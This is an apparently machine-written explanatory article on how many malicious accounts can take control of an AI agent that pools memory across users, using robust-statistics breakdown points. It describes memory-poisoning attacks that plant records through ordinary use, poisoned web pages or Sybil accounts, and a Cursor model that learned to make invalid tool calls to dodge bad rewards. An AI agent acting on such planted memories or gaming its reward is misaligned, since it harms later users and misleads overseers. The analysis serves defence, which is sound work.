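# How many malicious contributors a shared-memory AI agent can tolerate

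## How agents pool experience across users

A shared-memory AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that uses what it learned while serving one person to serve others. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it also lets one user's sessions change the help another user gets. If enough contributors are malicious, they control the agent, meaning that they can make it show a behaviour they chose, on the queries they chose, with at least some stated probability. The number of malicious contributors needed depends heavily on how the agent stores and reuses experience.

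### What an agent remembers

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it tools, such as a web browser or a terminal. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source agent framework, describes the usual loop. The model writes down a thought about what to do next, picks an action, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Everything it has read and written so far is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window empties when the session ends, so nothing carries over to the next task.

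Agents usually rely on memory to reuse what they learned in earlier sessions. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as storage for facts, preferences and past actions that outlives a single session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, adds logs of earlier tasks, the results of tool calls, lessons about procedure and past mistakes. With this memory, an agent can avoid repeating work and adapt to a person or a codebase without anyone retraining the model.

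An agent can do all of that with a memory that serves only one user. The argument for pooling memories is that people's tasks overlap. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, complains that millions of agents keep rediscovering the same bug fixes because each fix is lost when the session ends. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a quirk of that user's set-up. Operators can also point to large gains from memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits the feature with cutting first-pass errors by 97% in agents at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, though this is a vendor's figure about one customer.

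### Three ways of pooling

The simplest design keeps a library of past cases and leaves the model itself unchanged. When a user contributes an ordinary session, the system saves a record of it, such as a question with its answer or the log of a completed task. When a later user brings a similar problem, the system copies a few of the closest matches into the context window, and the model reads them before it starts work.

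To find similar records, most systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose a new user reports that a deployment times out during upload, and the embedding of that report is (0.8, 0.6). The pool holds four records:

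| Record | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Upload stalls late in a deployment; a longer timeout fixes it | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Deployment fails because an access token has expired | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| Large files upload slowly from the office network | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 |
| How to change the dashboard's colours | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 |

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists, drawn as arrows. Because all these arrows have length 1, the cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, which for the first record is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Top-k retrieval fetches the k records most similar to the current query. With k = 2, the agent reads the record about the timeout and the one about the token, and the other two don't affect this answer. Some systems match keywords instead, or combine the two methods, as Zhu and colleagues explain. Keyword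 matching handles exact terms well but misses records that describe the same problem in different words.

A second design stores general lessons instead of individual cases. Users again contribute their task logs, usually without doing anything special. A language model, here called the evolver, reads a batch of logs and writes or revises a skill, which is an instruction file that an agent loads when a task matches it. Every later user with a matching task gets the same file. SkillClaw, a research system from Alibaba, pools logs from all its users this way. Anthropic sells a related feature called "dreaming". According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a scheduled process reviews agents' sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes and preferences common to a team, and rewrites the memory. Customers can have the changes applied automatically or review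 them first. An operator can read a skill, but a single sentence in it may condense dozens of logs. Unless the system also records its sources, nobody can tell whose session the sentence came from.

The third design changes the model. Users contribute ratings, or behaviour that the operator treats as ratings. These contributions persist as small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so later users get a slightly different model. Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, does this with its Composer model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions, converts people's responses into reward signals, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits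 survived in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad reward. No attacker was involved, but this suggests how closely a model's behaviour can follow the training signal, including parts nobody intended.

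### Who pools, as of late 2026

Many agents don't pool memory across users, so the question of how many malicious contributors they can tolerate doesn't arise. The memory tool in VS Code keeps its notes on the user's own machine (Microsoft, *Use memory with agents in VS Code*), and SemaClaw keeps its knowledge base in plain files that the user owns. Zhu and colleagues treat any leak of memory between users as a security failure, whereas operators that pool memory want it to pass between users. In August 2026, Kerner judged in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that most of the year's work on agent memory had gone into helping one agent remember more about one user.

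Some products keep both private and shared memories. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, stores personal preferences that follow a user from project to project and, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026), do not affect anyone else. It also stores facts about a code repository, which it shares with every user of Copilot Memory in that repository. According to GitHub's documentation, which describes the feature as a public preview, the system creates a shared fact only in response to actions by someone with permission to change the code. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation against the current version before using the fact. When GitHub (2026) described the design in January, its engineers named outdated, incorrect and maliciously injected memories as their biggest concern. They had planted false memories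 in test repositories to see how the system responded.

Tencent's Team Memory, which went into beta in August, shares chat history, skills, documents and maps of code within a team. New items are private until someone shares them. Kerner found no process in Tencent's documentation for correcting a fact that other agents have already read and reused. Ding and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a corpus of 435 research works, which focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or repairing it.

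The newest entrant is Salesforce, the business-software company, which announced Agent Memory on 3 December. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, gives the example of a customer who tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, information that could then help a marketing agent. The customer is outside the company that runs the agents, but the information is about that customer, so a lie would probably mostly distort the company's picture of that one account.

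Some pools also cross organisations, and their operators have been cautious. Stack Overflow for Agents, in beta since June, lets coding agents search for and contribute fixes. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that every contribution belongs to a human account and needs approval before publication. Mozilla.ai, the AI company backed by Mozilla, runs a similar project called cq. It launched its public commons with entries from only its own staff, and its announcement, *cq exchange*, says a route for outside contributions was still being built.

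None of these memory products lets thousands of strangers write to a common store without review. Cursor's training loop is the closest match among deployed systems, because no person approves each user's reaction before it counts, although the company does test the resulting model. SkillClaw's design is similarly open. A tolerance figure would be most directly useful for these two systems. For the others, it indicates what would happen if the restrictions on contributions were removed or reviewers started approving everything.

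### From one user's session to another's

The agent helping the user whose deployment timed out might discover that a longer timeout fixes the problem and save the fix as a memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a memory into six phases, from writing to deletion. For counting attackers, a slightly different division into writing, storage, selection, combination and effect works better, because it separates the choice of records from what the model does with several of them at once.

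The first step is writing, in which the system turns the session into a record. An attacker can act at this step simply by using the product, because the system records his sessions too. Lin and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA as a demonstration that an attacker can get malicious records into an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with no access to the database.

During storage, the system indexes, merges and summarises records, and eventually deletes some. The attacker has no direct access at this stage but can exploit the rules for handling records. Lin and colleagues warn that a system which retains its most-used entries may keep a poisoned record while deleting honest ones. Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, but the 28 days may restart whenever it validates and uses the entry. A false fact would have to pass Copilot's check against the code each time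 to be kept this way, but in a system without such a check, repeated use alone could keep it stored. Summarising can also turn one bad record into a general lesson that seems more authoritative.

In the selection step, top-k retrieval picks the records for a new query, or a matching task triggers a skill. An attacker can influence this step by making his contribution more relevant. If he adds a fifth record to the small pool above, with embedding (0.96, 0.28), its similarity to the query is 0.94, so it replaces the record about the expired token as one of the two the agent reads. Training has no comparable step when the agent is used, because the adjusted weights are active in every session.

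The system then combines what it selected. With stored records, the model reads all k of them together and forms its own view, and nothing requires it to give them equal weight. An evolver reconciles a batch of logs in a similarly informal way, while training adds up the influence of many examples numerically. Agreement between an attacker's contributions helps him at this stage. *cq*, the post that introduced Mozilla.ai's project, proposes giving more weight to knowledge that multiple agents have confirmed across multiple codebases. This is sensible if the agents are independent, but it fails if one party runs all of them through Sybil accounts, which look like separate contributors but belong to one owner.

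The effect comes last, when the agent answers or acts in another user's session. By then the attacker has usually left, but the planted content remains. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes the security analyst David Kasabji on how this differs from prompt injection, the better-known attack of slipping malicious instructions into a conversation in progress. An injection's effect typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a planted memory can resurface weeks later in a conversation "the attacker has nothing to do with". Lin and colleagues report that a sufficiently prominent retrieved memory can even override the user's explicit instructions and determine which tools the agent uses. That session may then produce a new record through which the planted content can spread again.

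### Counting the contamination

A contributor is a user account whose interactions feed the shared memory, and the pool is the set of all records the agent can draw on. U is the number of contributors, of whom a are adversarial, and N is the number of records in the pool, of which m are poisoned. For example, if an agent has 10,000 users who have each contributed 10 records, then U = 10,000 and N = 100,000. If the agent retrieves k = 5 records per query, each answer uses 0.005% of the pool.

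The contamination fraction, ε, is the adversarial share of either contributors (a/U) or records (m/N). Suppose 100 accounts are malicious and everything they contribute is poisoned. Then a = 100 and m = 1,000, and both fractions are 1%. They are equal only because every account in the example contributes the same number of records.

A malicious record can also enter the pool when no attacker has an account. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents while it works for honest people, and it may store what it finds there. The survey by Lin and colleagues includes one attack through a manipulated web page that the agent visits during normal browsing, and another through instructions hidden in an external document. In both cases, an outsider's record enters the pool under the name of a user who did nothing wrong. Copilot's rule about write permission may not prevent this, because the system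 can pick up facts from proposed code changes that the project never accepted, according to GitHub's documentation. In a public project, a stranger may have written the proposal, and the main protection is then the check against the current code.

In the running example, suppose such an outsider's web page reaches 500 honest users and plants one poisoned record among each user's ten. There are still 100 malicious accounts, so a/U is still 1%. But m rises from 1,000 to 1,500, which makes m/N 1.5%, and 600 accounts, or 6% of the total, now contain poisoned records. Banning the 100 malicious accounts and deleting their records would leave a third of the poisoned records in place, while banning every account that contains one would also remove the 500 honest users.

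A tolerance that counts only malicious accounts assumes that honest users' sessions are clean. This is a generous assumption for an agent that browses the web or reads email, since an honest user's session can pick up poisoned content from either. The number of malicious accounts is therefore only a lower limit on the number that carry poison. In robust statistics, the breakdown point is the share of bad data at which an estimate fails, mostly regardless of why the data are bad.

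## Contamination models and breakdown points

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay useful when some of the data are wrong. To say how much bad data an estimate tolerates, a statistician has to specify how the bad data get in and what counts as failure. The standard definitions of both come from work on simple estimates such as averages, so they need some adjustment before they apply to an agent.

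### How bad data get in

The usual starting point is a model that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

Each data point comes from the honest distribution F₀ with probability 1 − ε and from H, which can be any other distribution, with probability ε. The statistician observes data from the mixture F but doesn't know H or which points came from it. In a pool of 100,000 records with ε = 1%, the expected number of poisoned records is 1,000. Because each record is an independent draw, the actual number will usually be within about 60 of that.

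That independence is unrealistic when an agent is under attack. An attacker with 100 accounts contributes ten records from each and can read the agent's answers before deciding what to write next. Frank Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, considered Huber's model too narrow in theory, but thought that it captured the most important departures from ideal data and that solutions designed for it worked well more generally. He was writing about errors in data, however, and an attacker who adapts is harder to deal with.

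Finite-sample models start from n actual data points, without probabilities, and let an adversary who has seen all the points do the worst he can. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) describes two versions. Under addition, the adversary adds m points of his own, so the contamination fraction is m/(n + m). Under replacement, he overwrites m existing points of his choice, so the fraction is m/n.

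The addition model fits a user who can only write new records, while the replacement model fits an attacker who takes over existing accounts or can edit what others have stored. A store with a size limit falls between the two, because new records push out old ones, including honest users' records that the attacker has no permission to edit.

### When an estimate breaks down

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that lets an adversary move an estimate as far as they like from its clean value. Hampel introduced it in his 1968 thesis for the limit of very large samples. Donoho and Huber gave the finite-sample version in 1983, according to Davies and Gather's *Breakdown and Groups* (2005).

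Suppose eleven users report how long a timeout, in seconds, their deployments needed:

20, 22, 25, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 35, 38, 40

The mean is 30. If the last user reports 1,140 instead of 40, the mean rises to 130, and a larger false value raises it further. One false report can move the mean by any amount, so its breakdown point is 1/11 here and 1/n for n reports, the lowest possible for any estimate.

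A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end leaves seven reports, whose average is again 30. If two users report enormous numbers, the trimming removes both. They still raise the average, because honest high reports survive the trimming in place of low ones, but they can't push it above 33.9. A third enormous report would survive the trimming, so the breakdown point is 3/11.

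The median, the sixth of the eleven reports in order, is also 30. Five false reports can raise it to at most 40, the highest honest value, but six can move it to any value. Its breakdown point is therefore 6/11, or ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for n reports, where the brackets mean rounding down. This approaches one half as n grows. Some texts, such as the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), count the most bad reports an estimator can withstand instead of the fewest that can break it, so they give 0 for the mean and 5/11 for the median.

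Embeddings are lists of numbers, and such lists have no natural order, so there is no middle one to take as the median. The geometric median is instead the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Serfling gives it the same count as the ordinary median, so its breakdown point is also about one half. Each data point can be thought of as pulling the estimate towards itself. In a mean, the pull grows with distance, so one very distant point can drag the estimate anywhere, whereas in a geometric median every point pulls equally hard at any distance. If the estimate drifted far away, the honest contributors' points would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and a minority of attackers could not hold it there.

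An M-estimator is an estimate at which the pulls of all the data points balance. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) proved more generally that, for single numbers, the breakdown point is one half if the pull is symmetric, never weakens with distance and stays below a fixed cap. Some rules for combining training updates also limit each participant's pull.

The breakdown point is a fraction, so attacks with similar breakdown points can require very different numbers of false reports. An attacker who can overwrite reports must replace six of the eleven to break the median. One who can only add reports must add eleven, which makes the contamination fraction 11/22. Both fractions are about one half, but adding takes almost twice as many false reports. With 10,000 honest accounts and one report from each, the attacker would have to hijack 5,000 accounts or register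 10,000 new ones.

In *Breakdown properties of location M-estimators*, Li and Zhang found that the replacement breakdown point can be smaller than the addition breakdown point, even in the limit of large samples. This happens for M-estimators whose penalty for distant points levels off. Serfling later argued that the two breakdown points always agree in that limit, so confusing them does no harm. The conflict seems to come from a gap in Serfling's proof for breakdown points that depend on the data. In one step, Serfling checks only a single choice of points to overwrite, although the definition lets the adversary pick the worst choice. An attacker who can choose which honest records to replace may therefore need a smaller share of the records than one who can only add new ones.

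### Why the limit is one half

An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding the same amount to every data point adds that amount to the estimate. This is a natural requirement because the estimate should rise by 100 seconds if every deployment needed 100 seconds more. All the estimators above satisfy it. No translation-equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n. Davies and Gather (2007) give a short proof in *The Breakdown Point*.

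To prove this for the eleven reports, suppose some translation-equivariant estimator survives any six false reports, meaning its estimate always stays within some distance M of its clean value T. Let six users add a large amount c to their true figures while the other five report honestly. By assumption, the estimate is within M of T.

Subtracting c from all eleven reports returns the six false ones to their true values and makes the five honest ones too low by c. This new data set contains only five false reports, so its estimate must also be within M of T. Subtracting c from every report also lowers the estimate by c, and two numbers that are c apart can't both be within M of T if c is more than 2M. The six users can make c as large as they like, so no such estimator exists.

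The limit doesn't apply to estimators without the symmetry. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) describes a hypothetical law that makes insurers use 75 as the life expectancy of every man, whatever the data show. Bad data can't change this estimate, so by the usual definition its breakdown point is 1, the highest possible. But the estimate is useless because good data can't change it either.

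A less obvious trick is to restrict the range of the answer. Suppose the agent averages the eleven reports but never sets a timeout below 0 or above 3,600 seconds. The result can't go to infinity, so by the classical definition it never breaks down. But a single user can raise the timeout to the 3,600-second limit by reporting 39,310 seconds instead of 40. In another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, the statistician Xuming He (2005) considers a similar construction mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the breakdown concept.

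Davies and Gather knew of no proof of a limit below 1 for reasonable estimators that did not rely on equivariance. One half is therefore not a universal limit for agents. An agent that can check records against something outside the pool, as Copilot checks its memories against the current code, can in principle reject 99 false records and use the one true one. The one-half limit applies when false records look just like honest ones and the agent has nothing outside the pool to tell them apart, so an adversarial majority determines the result.

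Requiring more symmetry can also lower the limit. In several dimensions, an estimate might have to change with the data whenever they are stretched or slanted, as well as when they are shifted. Davies and Gather show that for three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, no estimator that meets this requirement has a breakdown point above 1/3. The corresponding figure in d dimensions is 1/(d + 1), which would be about 0.1% for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. The geometric median avoids this limit because it doesn't follow stretching, so a high tolerance in many dimensions partly depends on giving up a symmetry that statisticians often want.

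### Why the classical definition fits agents badly

An agent produces text or takes an action. No natural distance between outputs such as "raise the timeout" and "delete the deployment" can grow without limit, and an answer of bounded length can take only finitely many forms. Under a literal reading of the classical definition, an agent would therefore never break down, just like the average with a restricted range, even though one wrong command can do all the harm an attacker wants.

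Statisticians have had similar trouble with bounded quantities, and Hampel held that "different needs require different definitions". Xuming He suggests that a classification rule breaks down when it does no better than a random guess. Genton and Lucas (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, propose that an estimate breaks down when it no longer carries information about the clean data, whatever its value. They consider a time series in which each value is some fraction of the previous one plus noise. One huge outlier can drive the usual estimate of that fraction to zero. Zero is in the middle of the permitted range, so the estimate looks ordinary even though it has become useless. An agent would break down in a similar way if all the records it retrieved came from the attacker, because its answer would be the same whatever honest users had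 contributed.

Davies and Gather object that being forced to a fixed value has little to do with whether an estimate is ruined. An insurer forced to use a life expectancy of 75 for every man would be fine if men lived to about 75, but using 65 would be a disaster. Breakdown should depend on how wrong the result is. The objection also holds for agents, since an agent that ignores its memory and answers correctly is not under anyone's control. A useful definition of breakdown therefore has to say which outcomes are bad.

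In their rejoinder, Davies and Gather define breakdown by treating a designated bad value as if it were infinitely far away and finding how much contamination can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to it. If there are several bad values, the definition might require that the adversary can reach at least one of them, or that it can reach each of them. The breakdown point is the smallest of the individual breakdown points in the first case and the largest in the second. They leave it to case-by-case judgement whether such a definition makes sense. It seems sensible for an agent whose operator can name disastrous behaviours, such as sending a customer's password to a stranger.

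### Thresholds and decisions

A more direct repair is to replace infinity with an amount of damage that matters. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define the threshold breakdown point of an estimate θ̂ on a data set x as

BP_η(θ̂, x) = (1/n) × min{m : |θ̂(y) − θ̂(x)| ≥ η for some y that differs from x in at most m points}

In words, it is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must overwrite to move the estimate by at least η. Letting η grow without limit gives back the classical breakdown point. They also define the m-sensitivity, the largest shift that an adversary can cause by overwriting m points. For the eleven timeout reports, the m-sensitivities in seconds are:

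| Reports overwritten | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | no limit | 3.9 | 4 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 5 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 8 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | 10 |
| 6 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Suppose deployments fail once the error reaches 4 seconds. The threshold breakdown point is then 2/11 for the median and 3/11 for the trimmed mean, so the trimmed mean tolerates more malicious contributors. The classical breakdown points are 6/11 and 3/11, which favor the median. The median would also have the higher threshold breakdown point, at 5/11, if deployments failed only once the error reached 9 seconds. Choosing an aggregation rule for its high classical breakdown point can therefore be a mistake when small errors cause failures.

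For M-estimators whose pull never weakens with distance, Ke and Avella Medina turn the definition into a formula. An adversary who wants to raise the estimate by η does best to overwrite the m smallest values with enormous ones. He succeeds once

m × ψ(∞) + Σ ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ̂ − η) ≥ 0, with the sum over i > m

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, ψ is the pull of a data point, and ψ(∞) is the cap on that pull. For the median, the pull is +1 for points above the estimate, −1 for points below it and 0 for points equal to it.

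To raise the median by 5 seconds, the adversary has to make the pulls at 35 sum to zero. If he overwrites three reports, five of the eight remaining honest reports are below 35, one is exactly 35 and two are above it, so their pulls sum to −3. His three false reports add +3, so he succeeds. With two false reports, the total is −2 and he fails. The fraction he needs is therefore 3/11, which matches the table. The calculation for lowering the median is the same with the directions reversed, and the threshold breakdown point is the smaller of the two fractions.

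Davies and Gather had pointed out two decades earlier that this precision sacrifices simplicity. Much of the classical definition's appeal is that it is simple, which it would no longer be if a large number replaced infinity. The median of any eleven numbers has a breakdown point of 6/11, but its threshold breakdown point depends on their values. If the honest timeouts were twice as spread out, all the finite shifts in the table would double. In simulations with 1,000 data points, Ke and Avella Medina found that samples with more extreme values tended to allow larger shifts and have lower threshold breakdown points. An agent's tolerance probably depends on its data in the same way. It could differ between two pools of equal size, or between two queries to one pool if honest users agree about one problem and disagree about the other.

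Many outcomes are decisions rather than quantities. A statistical test, for example, either rejects a hypothesis or doesn't. According to Ke and Avella Medina, Zhang's *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996) defines the breakdown point of a test as the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must change to reverse its decision. Suppose an agent switches to a slower upload method whenever the median report is above 27 seconds. Two false reports can lower the median from 30 to 26 and reverse the choice. If the cutoff were 21 seconds, the adversary would need five false reports.

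Ke and Avella Medina studied this effect in simulated samples of 500 to 2,000 points. They tested whether the centre of a bell curve was zero and bounded the share of the data an adversary would need to overturn a rejection. This share rose as the true centre moved away from zero. They also let the adversary influence the cutoff, which Zhang had treated as fixed. This better matches an agent that learns both what to do and how much evidence to require from the same pool.

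### What it means to control an agent

Zhang's definition comes close to fitting agents because it deals with discrete outcomes and doesn't involve infinity. None of these statisticians proposed the extension to agents below, which has to allow for an agent that may answer the same question differently each time.

Take a set of queries Q and a behaviour B, both of the attacker's choosing, and a probability p. The breakdown point of the agent for control is then

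ε*(Q, B, p) = (1/U) × min{a : some attack by a contributors makes P(B on a query from Q) ≥ p}

This is a share of contributors, not of records. The probability is over both the random draw of a query from Q and the agent's randomness, so an experimenter can estimate it by running an attack on a sample of queries and counting how often the attack succeeds.

For example, let Q be questions about deployments that time out during upload, let B be recommending a software package of the attacker's choice, and let p be 50%. Suppose that, among 10,000 accounts, the best possible attack by 29 of them produces the recommendation 45% of the time, and the best attack by 30 produces it 52% of the time. Then ε* is 30 out of 10,000, or 0.3%. A higher p might require many more accounts. If p is too low, the figure is meaningless. For instance, if the agent recommends that package 10% of the time without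 any attack, then at p = 10% it counts as controlled even with no malicious accounts. ε* also depends on whether the attacker registers accounts or hijacks them, and on how many records each account may write.

A targeted attack affects a narrow Q, whereas general damage makes the agent worse at most of its work. General damage is easier because any wrong answer will do, but harder because it has to affect many unrelated queries. An agent can therefore tolerate one much better than the other. Targeted attacks are harder to notice. If questions about upload timeouts make up one query in 1,000, an attacker who controls the answers to all of them lowers the agent's overall success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which an operator who watches only the average would probably miss.

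"Some attack" in the definition covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so no experiment can measure ε* directly. Ke and Avella Medina faced a similar problem with estimators that rescale the data before averaging, because they had no exact formula for the threshold breakdown point. They got an upper bound by trying a few specific patterns of contamination, and a lower bound from a separate argument about what no contamination could achieve.

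If a known attack on an agent succeeds with 30 of 10,000 accounts, the agent's breakdown point ε* is at most 0.3%. Even if every known attack fails with 30 accounts, a better one might succeed with three, so only a proof that covers all attacks within a budget, such as a certificate, can show that ε* is above some value.

The two kinds of bound can be far apart. Ke and Avella Medina's bounds nearly met for one family of tests. The bounds were further apart for Wald tests, in which contamination affects both the estimate and its margin of error, because the analysis bounded the two effects separately. An agent gives an attacker more places to intervene than a Wald test does, so its bounds will probably be further apart still. A tolerance based on known attacks is only an upper bound, and each stronger attack that someone discovers will lower it. An operator might still reasonably use it for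 planning, since the worst case is pessimistic by design.

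## Counting people instead of records

An attack can need far fewer people than a tolerance stated as a share of records suggests. Suppose the 9,900 honest users in the running example write ten records each, as before, but the 100 malicious users write 1,000 each. The pool then holds 99,000 honest records and 100,000 poisoned ones. The attackers are 1% of the contributors but wrote 50.3% of the records, so they could move even the median record as far as they liked.

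### Capping each person's records

The obvious remedy is a limit on how many records each account may contribute. Suppose honest users still write ten each and attackers always fill their quota. The table gives the number of malicious accounts, out of 10,000, that would supply half the pool:

| Cap per account | Malicious accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 910 | 9.1% |
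| 50 | 1,667 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50% |

The share of accounts matches the share of records only when the average honest user reaches the cap, and real usage is uneven. If half the honest users write two records and the rest reach a cap of ten, the honest average is six. Attackers who fill their quotas then need only 3,750 accounts, or 37.5% of the total. An operator can prevent this by giving every contributor the same total weight, however many records they write, but then a user with one hasty record counts as much as a developer with ten careful ones.

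A cap helps less than it could if the system then merges all the records without keeping track of who wrote them. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers trained on data from many sources, some of them corrupt. It proves that when a learner merges the data, attackers who control a share ε of the sources can, on some problems, push its error above ε/(8(1 − ε)) with probability greater than 1/20, however many records each source supplies. A learner that keeps track of which records came from the same person can do much better.

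### What a batch gives away

Suppose a longer timeout fixes 80% of stalled uploads. Each of 10,000 users tries it on ten uploads, and the system records the results. If 3,000 of the users are malicious and report ten failures each, the success rate over all records drops to 56%.

When the records are grouped by user, honest users average eight successes in ten uploads, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. An honest user would see ten failures in a row about once in ten million tries, so the operator can safely throw out all 3,000 false batches. To keep their batches from being thrown out, attackers have to report results that honest users often get. If they stay two standard deviations below the honest average, they lower the estimate to about 72%. With 1,000 uploads per user instead of ten, honest users' success rates vary a tenth as much, and the same strategy lowers the estimate only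 to 79.2%.

Qiao and Valiant (2017) generalized this in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. In their setting, each user supplies a batch of b samples, a fraction ε of the users is adversarial, and the goal is to estimate the probability of every possible outcome. Their method can reduce the error, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, to order ε/√b. No method can achieve a smaller order of error, even with infinitely many users.

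The square root comes from looking at whole batches. Two distributions that differ by a small amount x on single records differ by about x√b on batches of b records. Attackers who control a share ε of the batches can hide a difference of only about ε at the batch level, so they can make two distributions indistinguishable only if x√b is below about ε, or equivalently if x is below about ε/√b. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) points out that without batches, an error of at least ε is unavoidable however much data there is.

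Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm takes time exponential in the number of possible outcomes, and their proof covers only ε below 1/900, or 11 of our 10,000 accounts. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast method that works when any share of batches below one half is adversarial. For a given set of outcomes, it finds the median frequency across users and scores each batch by its distance from that median. It then deletes batches at random, favouring those with high scores, until the total score is low. Each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being adversarial. In simulations with up to 49% adversarial batches, the method did nearly as well as one given a list of the adversarial batches.

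The proven guarantee is much weaker than those simulations suggest. For ε up to 0.4 and enough users, the bound on the error is 100ε√(ln(1/ε)/b). Merging all the records gives an error of at most 2ε, so with 1% malicious users the bound is lower than that only when each user supplies more than about 11,500 records. With ten records each, the bound is too loose to be useful. The theory is a good guide to how tolerance grows with batch size, but an operator can't use it to work out a safe number of attackers.

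### More users don't wash out the attack

Konstantinov and colleagues showed that classifiers can benefit from batches too, if attackers control less than half the sources. Their method compares every source with every other and keeps a source if it is close to at least half of them. Two sources are close if every classifier under consideration has a similar error rate on both. Since attackers control less than half the sources, a malicious source that is kept must be close to at least one honest source, so training on it does little damage.

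In many common settings, the excess error of this method is of order

1/√((1 − ε)Ub) + ε/√b

if one ignores constants and logarithms. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as honest users contribute more data, and the second is the attackers' doing. With 10,000 users, ten records each and 1% malicious accounts, both terms are about 0.0032. In general, the two are about equal when the number of malicious accounts is the square root of the number of users. Beyond that point, recruiting more honest users barely helps if the malicious share stays the same.

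The same researchers proved that on some problems every method has more than a 1/20 chance of an error above ε/(8b), no matter how many users there are. An agent's operator therefore can't rely on adding users to eliminate the error caused by a constant share of attackers. Pooling can still be well worth the risk. By the same rough formula, a user who learned only from his own ten records would have an error of about 0.32, 50 times the total error of the pool with its 100 attackers.

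An attacker who inspects everyone's data before choosing which accounts to hijack may do more damage. The bound for that case replaces ε in the second term with its fourth root, which makes the term about 32 times larger when ε is 1%. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect this increase comes from their proof technique rather than the real strength of the attack.

### Honest users who disagree

All of these results assume that honest users' records are independent draws from the same distribution. Qiao and Valiant relax this slightly by letting each honest user's distribution differ from the common one by up to η. The achievable error is then of order η + ε/√b. The η term does not shrink as more users join or as each user writes more.

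In the upload example, suppose honest users' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points because their networks differ. With 1,000 uploads per user, the 3,000 attackers can then lower the estimate by about six points by staying two standard deviations below the average. They could lower it by only 0.8 points when honest users all had the same true success rate. Collecting more records per user won't fix this, because the users' true rates would still differ.

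Small groups with unusual needs have a worse problem. 100 honest users behind a company firewall where a longer timeout never works would each report ten failures out of ten, exactly like the malicious batches that the operator threw out above. If 100 attackers submit the same records, no rule based only on the records can keep one group and drop the other. So a defense that stops any 100 accounts from changing what an agent does also stops 100 honest users from teaching it anything, unless the operator can tell some other way that they are honest.

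In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memories, excluding records from less trusted sources looked like a good defence as long as those sources held only disposable content. When they held the evidence needed for the answers, retrieval fell to zero on all 120 questions. Any test of a filter should include honest records that look suspicious, because otherwise the filter can score well by discarding data that nobody needed.

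An operator could instead give each group its own answer. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao on honest sources that see different kinds of cases but agree on the right answer to each. In that setting, a learner can find a good classifier for each source despite the attackers, but cannot find one classifier that works for all of them. For an agent, though, a small group takes few accounts to infiltrate. If the firewall users share a memory among themselves, 100 malicious accounts are enough to match their number.

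### The price of an account

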